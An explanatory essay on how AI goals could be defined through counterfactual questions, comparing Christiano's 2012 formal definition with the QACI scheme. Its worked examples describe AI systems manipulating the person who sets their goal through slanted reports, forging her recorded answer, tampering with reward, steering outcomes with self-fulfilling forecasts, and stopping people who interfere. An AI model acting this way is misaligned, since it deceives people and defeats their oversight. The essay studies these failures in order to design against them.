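# Defining an AI's counterfactual questions by a computation or by a stored record

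## What a counterfactual question to an AI is, and how its definition can fail

A counterfactual query is a question about what would happen, or what someone would answer, if some condition were different. Several proposals for making powerful AI systems safe depend on such queries. The designers tell the system to act on the answer a certain person would give under good conditions, such as plenty of time to think, instead of writing down a goal for it. The system then has to work out or estimate that answer.

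Suppose an AI is to act on the answer that Ada, an engineer, would give to a question q after a week of thought. The question is whether a town should replace its ageing dam or keep it. Nobody asks Ada, and she never spends the week thinking about it, because she has other work and there may be ten thousand such questions. The AI still has to find out whether she would have answered "replace" or "keep", and then carry out her answer.

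Designers want such queries because nobody knows how to state directly what an AI should aim at. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, starts by admitting that its author's preferences probably have no simple specification. It defines the value of a possible world as how good the author would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". This approach, in which the goal is whatever a described process of reflection would conclude, is called indirect normativity. Christiano (2012), *A formalization of indirect normativity*, attributes it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A companion article, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, lists advantages the reflecting person could have over the real one, including more knowledge, more self-control and time to consider more arguments. It also requires that the arguments not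 be "hacking my brain", a condition that an AI with an interest in Ada's verdict could easily break.

### An answer worth changing

Keeping the dam takes little work compared with replacing it, which takes years. If the AI's score depends on how well it carries out Ada's verdict, the AI benefits more from a verdict of "keep". A query is manipulable when the AI can shift the answer and benefits from doing so.

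*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out the general case for agents that learn their reward function (the rule that scores their results) while already acting to maximize it. Its running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the reply as final. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it asks the mother, and so picks its own career while appearing to take advice. The paper calls such a learning process riggable because its expected result depends on what the learner does. If the parents are certain to agree, however, asking either one only reveals which kind of world the child lives in.

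Equal averages do not stop an agent from manipulating the process. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions so that it earns the point when the other side wins. Each reward function has probability one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process counts as unriggable. The agent still swaps them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

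Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, which they call uninfluenceable. A learning process has it if some fixed rule assigns probabilities over reward functions to every possible environment, and the agent learns about its reward only by learning which environment it is in. In symbols:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), with the sum running over all environments μ

Here R is a reward function and h is the agent's history of actions and observations. The history matters only as evidence about μ. By this standard, Ada's answer must be a fact that the AI discovers and that its actions do not influence.

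An AI whose only task is forecasting can have the same kind of stake. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, study oracles, which are AI systems that can only answer questions. In their simulation, a company's profit after a public forecast is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If the forecast is 6, a company on course for a profit of 6 ends up with 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The only forecast that comes true for this company is 10.5, so an oracle rewarded for matching the actual profit would announce 10.5. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe an oracle that predicts a company's stock will be worth nothing in a week. People trust the prediction, the company goes bankrupt, and the oracle receives its full reward. If Ada hears the AI's forecast of her verdict, the forecast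 may similarly lead her to a verdict that matches it.

### Tampering with Ada or with her reply

The simplest way to define the query is to point at something in the AI's world model, the internal description of variables and causal links that it uses to make predictions. People seem to handle everyday counterfactuals in a similar way. *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* describes someone who mentally switches "yesterday's weather" from sunny to rainy and reruns the computation of how the picnic went, although the switched variable may not match any definite part of physical reality. For Ada, the designers would find the variables for the question in front of her, the time she has and the answer she gives. They would then set the question to q and the time to a week, and have the AI read off the resulting answer.

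Now suppose the AI's score depends on that reading. An accurate model includes the causes of Ada's answer, such as what she has read, whom she trusts and how tired she is. The hypothetical week begins with Ada as she is, so anything the AI does to her beforehand carries over into it. Suppose the AI scores 10 if her verdict is "keep" and 1 if it is "replace". If Ada, left alone, would say "keep" with probability 0.2, the AI's expected score is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. If a month of slanted reports on dam repair would raise that probability to 0.9, the expected score rises to 9.1. A planner that ranks plans by expected score will send the reports whenever doing so lowers its score in other ways by less than the difference, 6.3, even if nobody built in a wish to deceive.

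The AI can also leave Ada alone and alter the channel that carries her reply. If the variable the designers picked out actually tracks the text in a file under Ada's name, the AI can write "keep" into the file itself and score 10 with certainty. Everitt and colleagues model the same incentive in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The agent can modify the physical system that computes its reward, and doing so may produce more reward than doing the task. In the remedy they describe, the agent predicts the consequences of each plan but scores every plan by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by altering the function later. This is easiest to build when the agent already knows its reward function, which Ada's AI does not, because it still has to find out her verdict.

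Designers can close some of these routes by setting the hypothetical week in the past, for example on the Monday before anyone switched the AI on. A report the AI sends on Tuesday can't change what Ada was like on Monday. But "Ada", "Monday" and "answer" are still variables in the AI's model, and a capable AI will eventually change its model.

### When the model's basic terms change

An ontology shift is a change in the basic terms of a world model, after which an old variable may refer to nothing or to something else. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) opens with the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers specified this goal in terms of the movement of atoms. Someone then replaces the agent's model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not basic objects.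 The new model may contain no reference to atoms, so the agent can no longer evaluate its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan.

He builds a translation from the states of the new model to the states of the old one, and values each new state by the old state (or mixture of old states) that it translates to. A good translation lets each model be used to approximate the other's predictions. For example, translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give something close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

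De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns the corridor has five squares. A computer search for the best translation, run ten times from random starting points, matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle square had no counterpart, and the search divided it almost evenly between the old second square (0.503) and the old third (0.496).

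The division does no harm to de Blanc's own goal, because the right end in the old model is still the right end in the new one. If the agent's goal is instead to stand on the old second square, the same translation gives the five new squares values of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so standing on the middle square counts as about half a success. No observation could settle whether that value is correct, because the old model did not contain the distinction.

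Ada's answer can come apart in the same manner. Let the old model have just two states for the end of her week, "Ada answers replace" and "Ada answers keep", worth 1 and 10 to the AI as before. A finer model replaces it, with separate variables for what Ada concludes and what she writes down. That makes four states, and the AI needs to know what each is worth:

| State in the finer model | Worth if the text is the answer | Worth if the conclusion is the answer | Worth on an even split |
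|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes "replace", writes "replace" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Concludes "keep", writes "keep" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Concludes "replace", writes "keep" | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Concludes "keep", writes "replace" | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |

If Ada has always written what she thought, every past observation falls in the top two rows, where all the translations agree. They disagree when Ada concludes "replace" but writes "keep", perhaps because of a threat or a misleading form. If what she writes counts as her answer, an AI that can easily produce that state gains 9 points over an honest "replace". The even split still leaves a gain of 4.5 points. Only the reading by conclusion removes this incentive, and a still finer model, in terms of nerve cells, may have no single variable for what Ada concludes. So an ontology shift makes the query less precise and can also give the AI new ways to tamper.

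De Blanc considers defining the goal over the agent's own inputs, as in AIXI, a theoretical agent due to Marcus Hutter. The set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and an input signal is only a proxy for those changes, which the agent may try to manipulate. For Ada, this approach would mean defining her answer as the bytes that arrive in the file. That definition would still apply however much physics changed, but an AI could satisfy it by forging the bytes. De Blanc calls his own method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large models.

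Some concepts are guaranteed to survive a change of model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, and ask when the first agent's variable must be a function of the second's. They assume that the observations come in separate parts and that each agent's hidden variables fully account for the connection between the parts. The guarantee then holds exactly when each part alone is enough to determine the first agent's variable. Their standard example is temperature. Each large chunk of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk carries no further information about another. De Blanc's temperature goal may therefore survive a change of model better than his example suggests.

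Ada's hypothetical answer does not clearly meet the conditions. If she had really given a verdict and several people had written it down, that verdict would come close to meeting them, since any of the copies would reveal it. But a week that never happened leaves no copies, and two models can agree on every actual observation while disagreeing about how that week would have ended. Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that people and neural networks tend to arrive at similar concepts in practice. This evidence makes it more likely that something recognizable as "Ada's answer" survives many changes of model, but it offers little protection against an AI that gains from precisely the cases where the old and new concepts differ.

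### Weighing one model against another

An AI that can replace its model needs a way to compare candidate models. The usual theoretical tool is the universal prior, a probability distribution over all computable hypotheses. It treats each hypothesis as a program that produces predictions and gives a program of L bits a weight of 1/2^L, so each additional bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, while a 20-bit program gets 1/1,048,576, about a thousand times less. The description length of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

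The universal prior favours shorter programs, but evidence can outweigh that preference. If the four-square corridor takes a program of 100 bits and the five-square corridor one of 103, the odds before any observation are 8 to 1 in favour of four squares. A single observation that is 50 times as probable on five squares changes the odds to 50 to 8 in favour of five, which gives the AI good reason to drop the model in which its designers wrote the goal. The universal prior is an idealization, because no program can compute it exactly, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. Description length still matters for Ada too, because identifying her from outside the AI's model, as the simplest process that fits certain data, requires a measure of simplicity.

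A query's anchor is whatever fixes its meaning, and a variable in the AI's own model is a weak anchor. Christiano would define Ada's answer as the output of an exactly specified computation, which stays the same mathematical object whatever the AI comes to believe about the world. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, instead use a stored record, a long string of bits on a real computer that picks out Ada's place and time within a mathematical description of the world. Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, uses real people and real events, and makes the condition in the question depend on a chance event that the AI cannot manipulate.

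## The case for defining the answer as the output of a computation

The number of primes below 2^(2^100) is definite. Nobody knows it or will ever count that far, but its definition fits on one line and no discovery in physics could change it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post, uses a similar comparison to explain the goal Christiano proposed for an AI in April 2012. He described a program that starts from a model of one real person. The modelled person gets a computer of unlimited power and as much time to think as she likes, and at the end the program returns a number. The AI's goal is to maximize that number.

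Christiano discussed the essay with readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, under the title *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*. Extrapolating someone's values means working out what those values would become after more thought. The participants call the program's two ingredients H, a mathematical description of a particular human brain, and T, an idealized computer that H can use. Here H will describe the brain of Ada, the engineer who has to judge a dam.

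### From a record of Ada to a program

Nobody can write out Ada's brain as a program, so the definition has to get H from data. Suppose the designers put Ada in a closed room where a screen and a keyboard are her only contact with the outside, and log everything that reaches her and everything she sends back. Bostrom calls this arrangement the "crypt". In *What is paul-boxing?*, a reply evidently by Christiano describes the model of her as the simplest one consistent with this record. The LessWrong participants also mention brain scans and a brute-force search for a model that explains them.

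Let the record D consist of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where xᵢ is everything Ada has seen up to moment i and yᵢ is what she then does, or what the scanner then shows. The definition of H is:

H = the shortest program p for which p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n

People and scanners are noisy, so a workable version would weigh a program's length against how well it predicts the record, as the universal prior does. The definition only has to specify which program a search through every program in order of length would find, and nobody has to carry out that search.

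The record has to be long for this to work. Suppose a program that imitates Ada's reasoning takes 1,000 bits, and a program that stores her yes-or-no answers takes 50 bits plus one for each answer. After 500 answers, the storing program takes 550 bits, so the definition would select it even though it is useless for any question Ada has not already answered. After 2,000 answers, it takes 2,050 bits, and the program that imitates her reasoning is shorter. A realistic model of a brain would take vastly more than 1,000 bits, which is a good reason to include scans in the record, since they yield far more data per minute than typing does.

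*What is paul-boxing?* addresses the common worry that minds are fragile, so that a small error in the model would produce someone quite unlike Ada. It argues that this fragility helps, because a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions, which allow an observer to rule it out. If a wrong model has an independent 1% chance of being ruled out at each recorded moment, its chance of surviving 1,000 moments is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Checking predictions against the record cannot rule out a model that fits the whole record and goes wrong only afterwards. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already described one such case, in which the shortest account of a person's behaviour is an account of the whole universe.

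### The computer and the deliberation

After fixing H, the definition connects it to T. Ada types a program, T runs it, and she receives the result as her next input. The running time doesn't matter, because nobody is waiting. Ada can type one line to run a calculation that would occupy every computer on Earth for a trillion years, then read the result on the next line.

One participant in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* suspected that specifying T would be as hard as building a safe question-answering AI, because the machine might alter the person to make it easier to explain things to her. The reply was that T needs no intelligence of its own. T could be the mathematical definition of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, or a formal specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. Ada would have to write anything cleverer herself.

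Programs that never finish are a more awkward problem. If Ada starts one by accident, T never replies, she gets no further, and the number that the AI is supposed to maximize does not exist. A cut-off after, say, a million years of running time would catch most accidents. But Christiano wants her to be able to run arbitrarily long calculations eventually, which rules out a fixed limit, and he thought that a complete safeguard would run into unresolvable problems of self-reference. A participant proposed keeping the limit and adding an instruction that tells Ada whether a given program would ever stop. No real computer can do this for all programs, but a mathematical definition can include such an instruction. It would make the output somewhat harder for an AI to reason about.

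Ada then thinks, for a hundred years in the essay's informal example. One reader imagined being kidnapped, shut in a box and told to spend a lifetime on one obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. After ten years you might be mentally ill, and you might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the example was not quite right, because the person in the actual proposal has unlimited computing power. She would probably begin by making herself an extremely pleasant place to work. She could also create a community of copies of herself, emulations of other people (programs that reproduce the workings of their brains), or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

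Some difficulties remain even in pleasant surroundings. Simulating a world like Earth also means simulating its suffering, and a participant doubted that any moral person would do it. Christiano pointed out that Ada would soon realize she was in a hypothetical situation, because nobody has an infinitely powerful computer. This might change her views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter, in a way that the real Ada's views might never have changed.

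### Why the output is a single number

Suppose Ada and her colleagues conclude, after a thousand years of study, that the town should keep its dam. Their conclusion has to reach the AI in some form. An obvious choice is a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every possible state of the world, which the AI would maximize. Christiano's program instead takes no input and returns one number, say between 0 and 1. He called this a utility function too, which confused readers, and one of them proposed the term "utility value".

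A program without inputs has only one possible result, but that result can still depend on what the AI does, because Ada can simulate the AI. Suppose she runs a simulation of the AI and its surroundings on T, watches whether it follows her verdict, and returns 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. The real AI and an accurate simulation of it run the same code on the same observations, so they make the same choice. If the real AI follows her verdict, the program therefore returns 0.9.

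The AI doesn't know Ada's verdict and cannot run the program, but it can estimate how likely each verdict is. If it gives "replace" a probability of 0.8, then replacing the dam has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, while keeping it has an expected value of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The AI replaces the dam, although keeping it would be less work, because the ease of an option doesn't affect its expected value unless Ada wants it to.

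For this to work, an AI must treat a mathematical result as depending on its own choice, even though it has no physical contact with the calculation. The participants had in mind updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy by working out what would follow if its own program had that policy. The same dependence makes acausal influence possible, since an AI that Ada models might affect her deliberation just by being the kind of AI it is.

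In return, the designers have much less to define. A later Arbital article by Christiano describes what they would have to define for a more ordinary goal. If the goal is a function U(w) over possible worlds w, the AI has to choose the action a with the highest expected U(w), given that it does a. The designers must then supply a probability distribution over worlds and say exactly what "given that it does a" means, which philosophers disagree about. The article replaces U(w) with U′(a), which is how good Christiano would judge the action a to be after idealized reflection. The reflecting person then decides what the distribution should be and how to interpret "given that". The 2012 number leaves even less for the designers to define, since it doesn't require a list of actions.

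| Form of the goal | What the designers define beforehand | What they leave to Ada |
|---|---|---|
| A value for each possible world | What a possible world is, how likely each one is, and what it means for the AI to take an action | Which worlds are good |
| A value for each action | What the AI's possible actions are | Which actions are good, and how to think about their consequences |
| One number, from a program without inputs | The program itself | What to value, what to compare, and how the number should depend on the AI |

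Christiano admits in the Arbital article that leaving decision theory to the reflecting person feels a bit like cheating. Under any definition, a successful AI still has to reason well about the consequences of its actions. But the designers avoid committing in advance to a philosophical account that may be wrong. All three forms also need an AI that can pursue them, and for a number without inputs this is probably the most demanding requirement, because it involves unusual reasoning.

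Ada can also use the number to influence how the AI itself works. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, Christiano hoped that the people in the program could steer the AI in detail, for instance by encouraging it to replace itself with a completely different kind of agent. If Ada came to believe that an AI should not work by maximizing a number, she could return 0.9 only if the AI rebuilt itself to work differently. The maximizing would then be temporary, and the designers would not need a correct theory of value when they switched the AI on.

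A sceptical participant thought it impossible to make a self-contained abstract map of the world, and said that any solution had to include the process of making observations. They also asked why something as simple as a real number should be enough to express what people value. Steering answers the second point fairly well, because the number only has to reward the right conduct, not describe it. The first point is harder to answer. Ada receives no information from outside after the recording ends, so to judge the AI's conduct she would have to calculate the AI's actual surroundings and then find the AI among everything she had simulated. Unlimited computing power makes this conceivable, but a program without inputs cannot check that she found the right one.

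### What speaks for the definition

Christiano valued the definition because it states the goal precisely enough for critics to make concrete objections, though he told LessWrong readers that nobody would want to run an AI with the values he laid out. The discussion supports him to some extent. Readers argued about infinite loops and the specification of T, and such arguments can have definite answers. A proposal to build an AI that "respects human values" would not have given them anything as specific to argue about.

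The definition is exact and names no variable in the AI's world model, so it also avoids the failures of a query that points at such variables. Giving the real Ada slanted reports does not change H, and a file forged under her name does not enter the calculation. An ontology shift may change what the AI believes about the number, but not the number itself.

The definition also lets designers leave hard philosophical questions to someone with more time, such as whether happiness is all that matters or how to compare one person's loss with another's gain. In his opening post, Christiano describes people as living under the threat of catastrophe and argues that they should focus on avoiding death and delegate whatever philosophical work they can. On fragile values, he explains in his reply in *What is paul-boxing?* that he would use a description of a person only to define a target indirectly,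 such as "do whatever it is that people want", with advice like asking them when the time comes. Small flaws in the description would then do less harm than flaws in a direct list of values, because almost any version of Ada would see the sense in asking.

One reader asked what would happen once humans had changed themselves so much that a model of a present-day brain was out of date. The reply was that H only starts the process, and that Ada could then simulate, among many other things, the kinds of minds humans might become and take those minds' views into account.

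Christiano did not think the construction was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible". By this he meant a goal that does not obviously lead to terrible consequences when an AI pursues it without caveats or restrictions. Most goals that are easy to state precisely do badly on this test. For example, an AI with the unrestricted goal of keeping the dam standing might fill the valley with concrete and stop anyone who tried to interfere.

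Because of the word "obviously", a goal can meet the bar and still have terrible consequences that nobody has noticed. One participant in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* suggested that if people's real values turn out to be largely selfish, the simulated people might realize this and get the AI to serve them instead of the people outside. The same participant thought that indirect normativity in general has trouble with selfish values, because a copy of Ada who wants good things for "me" no longer means the original. Christiano's program is especially vulnerable to this problem because everyone whose thinking determines the number lives inside the calculation.

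### What the definition takes from the real Ada

Mathematics alone does not single out Ada, because there is a program for every possible person and hers has no mathematical property that marks it as hers. Only D, the record from the closed room, is specific to her. If the designers replaced D with a record of Bob, the plumber, and changed nothing else, the text would define the goal by Bob's deliberation. The program that serves as the anchor therefore depends on a physical event, in which a person sat in a room and instruments recorded what happened.

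This dependence is much narrower than that of a query about "Ada" in the AI's world model. Once the designers have copied D into the definition, it is a fixed string of digits, and nothing the AI does later can alter what it defines. Before then, someone could change which program the search would find by editing the log or by showing Ada slanted reports while the instruments are running. The designers therefore have to finish and check the recording before they switch on any AI with an interest in the result. They don't have to repeat it for each question, because H accepts new inputs, so a single record could serve for the dam question and many others.

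The designers also make choices when they record, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that these are value judgements in disguise. For example, its author is less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but the capacity to suffer is part of what makes people care about suffering, which is a reason to keep hunger in. Since the model will run for hundreds of subjective years, the post predicts that each such choice will strongly affect the outcome. With Christiano's method, the designers don't choose the model's features one by one. If hunger affects Ada's recorded behaviour, the shortest program that fits the record will probably include it. But the designers still choose the person, the day and the instruments. The post calls the chosen person a "philosopher-sovereign" and predicts bitter disagreement about who it should be.

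### Whether Ada is up to the task

The first commenter in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* welcomed the idea but worried that the person in the model might not be intelligent enough. A village fool would presumably fail, so there must be some minimum intelligence, and the commenter didn't see how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent human is above it. The hope expressed in reply was that an AI as smart as people could reason about what the process would output, since people can, perhaps after noticing that it could watch them or ask them. The AI would then only have to understand roughly what is going on in the definition. According to the reply, this assumes that the process works, and works for the reasons its designers believe.

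That answer is mostly about the AI's ability. It gives no reason to think Ada herself is clever enough, and if she is a poor philosopher, an AI that predicts her correctly will carry out a poor philosopher's conclusions. A better answer is that she has resources to draw on and doesn't have to solve everything alone.

Another participant thought that creating a community to help Ada would be far too hard for one person. She would first have to build emulations of people who do not exist in the simulation. Then she would have to organize them into a productive society and keep their values from drifting, while also keeping her own values steady. Copying herself would be easier, since the designers could give her the program H as data, but the copies would share her blind spots.

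One participant also raised a more mundane worry, that someone with complete control over her surroundings might put off the work forever. She might begin by simulating an attractive companion, then go on to greater pleasures. Even a diligent Ada would have to build her world from nothing, and her early choices would shape the later ones, so small differences at the start might lead to quite different conclusions. The participant allowed that the result might still be good enough, and suggested testing such arrangements empirically. Designers could watch how real people behave when they have comfort, time and an open-ended task, but they could not test a thousand years of it or unlimited computing power, which are the conditions in which the trouble would arise.

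In the Arbital article, Christiano considers whether idealized reflection is "up to it" in the narrower sense that the reflecting person could understand the consequences of each action. He thinks she only needs to be as wise as the AI. If replacing the dam has some benefit that the AI cannot foresee her appreciating, that benefit cannot guide the AI's choice anyway. He adds that a process people would trust with the entire future has to meet a much higher standard than one that only works out the consequences of today's actions. This seems right, and it means that Ada's knowledge of dams matters less than whether her judgement and character would survive conditions that no human being has ever lived in.

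### Whether researchers should do the work themselves

Another critic rejected the whole strategy, arguing that it is superficial to want to solve a problem by creating an army of simulated people to work on it. The critic thought we might as well try to solve the problem ourselves now, instead of handing it to people who do not exist, on hardware that does not exist, and compared the plan to fighting global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to the problem. In the critic's view, the plan could make sense only for a team that had very little time but an extraordinarily powerful computer.

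Another participant replied that the plan needs no such computer. It is a goal specification, which programmers could write directly into a self-improving AI that starts out on weak hardware. The AI can follow the goal that a program would output by reasoning about what the output is likely to be, without running the program. This answers the critic's point about hardware, provided that such reasoning is feasible and that the AI doesn't consume vast resources attempting it.

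Christiano accepts the critic's other condition, a severe shortage of time, and it is his main reason for delegating. So the disagreement is largely about how much time there is. Living researchers have a clear advantage if they have decades, because they can publish their mistakes and correct one another, whereas nobody outside can inspect a deliberation that never takes place. If they have only a few years, they may have to choose between an unfinished theory of value and a precise description of someone who could finish it.

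Delegation would still leave the researchers with work to do in either case. One participant distinguished pointing the AI at a program's output from arranging the program so that its output is good. This participant thought that the arrangement should stay simple, because it is meant for basic philosophical research that nobody yet knows how to do, and that the designers should concentrate on safeguards for that research. But the designers have to understand from the start how the AI uses the output, because they cannot stop it later. The same participant suggested a simpler plan, in which the AI yields control of the world to the simulated researchers after a set number of steps. Christiano answered that the same thinking had led him to his own proposal, but that an AI that "yields control" seemed problematic to define. He regarded his proposal, in which the AI tries to raise a number,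 as the default way to attempt this.

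## The case for a stored record, and how it is found in a mathematical world

Christiano's definition rebuilds Ada from a long record of her behaviour. QACI, a scheme by Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson, who worked at a research group called Orthogonal, avoids this. In QACI, the real Ada sits at a computer that holds a large file of random bits. The file only marks a place and a time, and contains nothing about her. Applying the laws of physics to everything around that place gives Ada, her office and whatever she does next.

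QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". The interval is the time between a stored question and a stored answer, which is rerun mathematically with a different question. Leake and Persson call each stored string a blob. Their definition needs what they call a location, which picks out the blob in a complete mathematical description of the world and specifies what the world would be like if other bits were in its place.

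### Why random bits

In a dialogue explaining the scheme, Leake says it locates raw strings of bits instead of people or agents because strings allow "information-theoretic guarantees". The simplest guarantee is that accidental matches are very unlikely. An unrelated string of 1,000 bits matches a random blob of the same length with probability 1/2^1000, or about 1 in 10^301. If the world had 10^100 places where such a string could sit, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, the expected number of accidental matches would be about 10^-201.

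Bits can also be written in matter in many ways, for example as electric charges or magnetized spots, forwards or backwards. If every program of up to 300 bits counts as a way of reading a place, there are about 4 × 10^90 ways, and the expected number of accidental matches is still below 10^-110. Leake has in mind a file of several gigabytes, and one gigabyte is eight billion bits. Nobody can do this calculation for "a person like Ada", because nobody has an exact test for what counts as one. The calculation covers only accidental matches, not deliberate copies, which match perfectly.

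Leake took part of the idea from PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a proposal by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, provides the underlying theory, including an operation called the bridge transform that determines which computations a universe runs. PreDCA also starts from descriptions of whole universes and looks for the user in the AI's past, but it looks for an agent rather than a blob. An agent is a precursor if the AI would not have existed had that agent behaved in some other way. The AI would then sort the human precursors from the rest, infer what they want and help them get it. Leake worried that the sorting might select a nearby fly or evolution. A blob needs no definition of an agent and no test for being human, but it doesn't identify anyone either, so if Bob is at Ada's desk that day, the blob leads to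 him.

Physical things are also hard to define in a way that still works after an ontology shift. In the discussion of *orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, a defender of QACI thinks that robustly defining "diamond" for an AI meant to make as many diamonds as possible is harder than aligning an AI with human values. Blobs with a causal link to a human are supposed to be easier to define. But using them means the designers give power to that human, and if the people in the interval wanted diamonds, the AI would maximize diamonds.

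The claim that blobs are easier is plausible, because the string 1011 is the same whether matter consists of atoms or of quantum fields. But how a hard disk stores the string depends on the physics, so something has to translate between the string and its physical form. QACI's definition includes every possible translating program, weighted against the others, so the designers don't have to write one themselves.

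### A world made of mathematics

Leake and Persson describe the world as a sequence of world-states, each a complete description of everything at one moment. A starting state, α, fixes how a universe begins and the rules by which it develops. These rules give a weight to every later state, starting from α. In a quantum universe, the many states with weight would correspond to the branches of the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch.

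The designers don't have to know the correct physics. In the version that Leake and Persson sketch, α can be any starting tape of a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealized quantum computer that can run any quantum program. If our physics can run on such a machine, some tape runs it. Simpler tapes get more weight. Leake also answers the objection that real physics may use numbers with infinitely many digits. A program can compute one step of the universe with one binary digit of precision, then start again and compute two steps with two digits, and so on. For any finite stretch of history, the approximation eventually becomes so good that nobody inside could distinguish it from the exact physics.

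The weight also falls with time. The n-th step of a universe gets a weight proportional to 1/(n+1)², so the millionth step has a weight of about 10^-12. Leake considered an exponential decrease but rejected it. A universe needs a great many steps before it contains a computer, and if each step had half the weight of the one before, the millionth would already have a weight of about 10^-301,030.

The blob occurs more than once in such a collection of universes, because one of them is a program that counts upwards in binary and eventually writes down every file that anyone has ever stored. The weights therefore have to make such copies count for very little. The counting program needs about 2^n steps to reach a typical blob of n bits, which gives that moment a weight of about 1/4^n, or about 10^-602 for 1,000 bits. If our own universe took 10^200 steps to reach Ada's office, its weight for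 age would be far larger, at about 10^-400. Our universe also loses weight because it needs a more complicated starting tape than the counting program does, but that loss is fixed, and the designers can make the counting program's weight as small as they like by using a longer blob.

Leake is not very confident in this model of physics. The method for locating a blob needs only a set of world-states and weights on them, so a better model could replace this one.

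### Taking one blob out and putting another in

Leake introduces the method with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change by fixed rules. A program that takes the whole grid as input finds the blob if the string it returns is the blob. For example, a world of eight cells could have the state 10110010, where the first four cells, 1011, are the blob on Ada's computer and the last four, 0010, are her notes.

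To define what the world would be like with a different blob, Leake has the program, f, return both the blob and a second string, τ (tau), which stands for everything else in the world. Here f splits 10110010 into the blob 1011 and the remainder 0010. A second program, g, takes τ and any string of the same length as the blob, and builds a world-state from them. If g receives 0001 and the same τ, it returns 00010010, which is the world with a different file and the same notes. The lengths must match because otherwise it would make little sense to talk of replacing bits.

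*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier draft of the scheme, already splits a world in this way, with a function it calls a "carver". It also extracts data from other worlds by the same method, and its author expected the result to be garbage in the immense majority of them. The hope was that the cases that worked would outweigh the rest. The 2023 formalization adds a strict check. For every string b″ of the right length, f must recover exactly what g put in:

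f(g(b″, τ)) = (b″, τ)

The small world has sixteen such strings, and the pair has to pass the test for all of them. This rules out an f that always returns 1011, because it still returns 1011 after g has inserted 0001.

Other unwanted pairs still pass the check. In one, f reads the first four cells correctly but keeps nothing else, so τ is empty, and g fills the last four cells with zeros. In another, f reads the wrong cells. It takes the last four, 0010, and combines them with the constant 1001 by exclusive or, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. The result is 1011, the same as the blob. To insert 0001, g combines it with 1001 in the same way and writes the result, 1000, into the last four cells. When f reads those cells again, it gets 0001 back, as the check requires.

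| Pair of programs | Remainder τ | World after inserting 0001 | Passes the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the first four cells | 0010 | 00010010 | Yes |
| Always returns 1011 | The whole world | No suitable world exists | No |
| Reads the first four cells and forgets the rest | Empty | 00010000 | Yes |
| Reads the last four cells and combines them with 1001 | 1011 | 10111000 | Yes |

The first pair gives Ada a new question and leaves her notes alone, while the forgetful pair gives her the new question but erases her notes. The pair with the constant changes her notes but leaves the old random file on her computer, so she never sees the new question. A character in Leake's dialogue objects that the definition looks circular, since f and g are tested only against each other. The reply is that the definition leaves f and g many degrees of freedom, "perhaps too much". The rest of the selection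 has to come from the weights.

### The weight of a location

The formalization writes a location as a function γ, which takes a string and returns the world-state with that string in the blob's place. It then gives each γ a weight. Written out as an ordinary sum, the formula is:

Loc(γ) = Σ K(f, g | ξ) × δ(ω) × (1/2^n) × S(ω, g(b′, τ)) / [R(g) + R(f)]

Here b is the actual blob, n is its length, ω is a world-state in which f finds b, and b′ is a string that g puts in b's place. The sum runs over all pairs of programs, all suitable world-states and all 2^n strings b′. It counts only pairs that pass the check and whose g agrees with γ. If several pairs produce the same γ, their weights add up.

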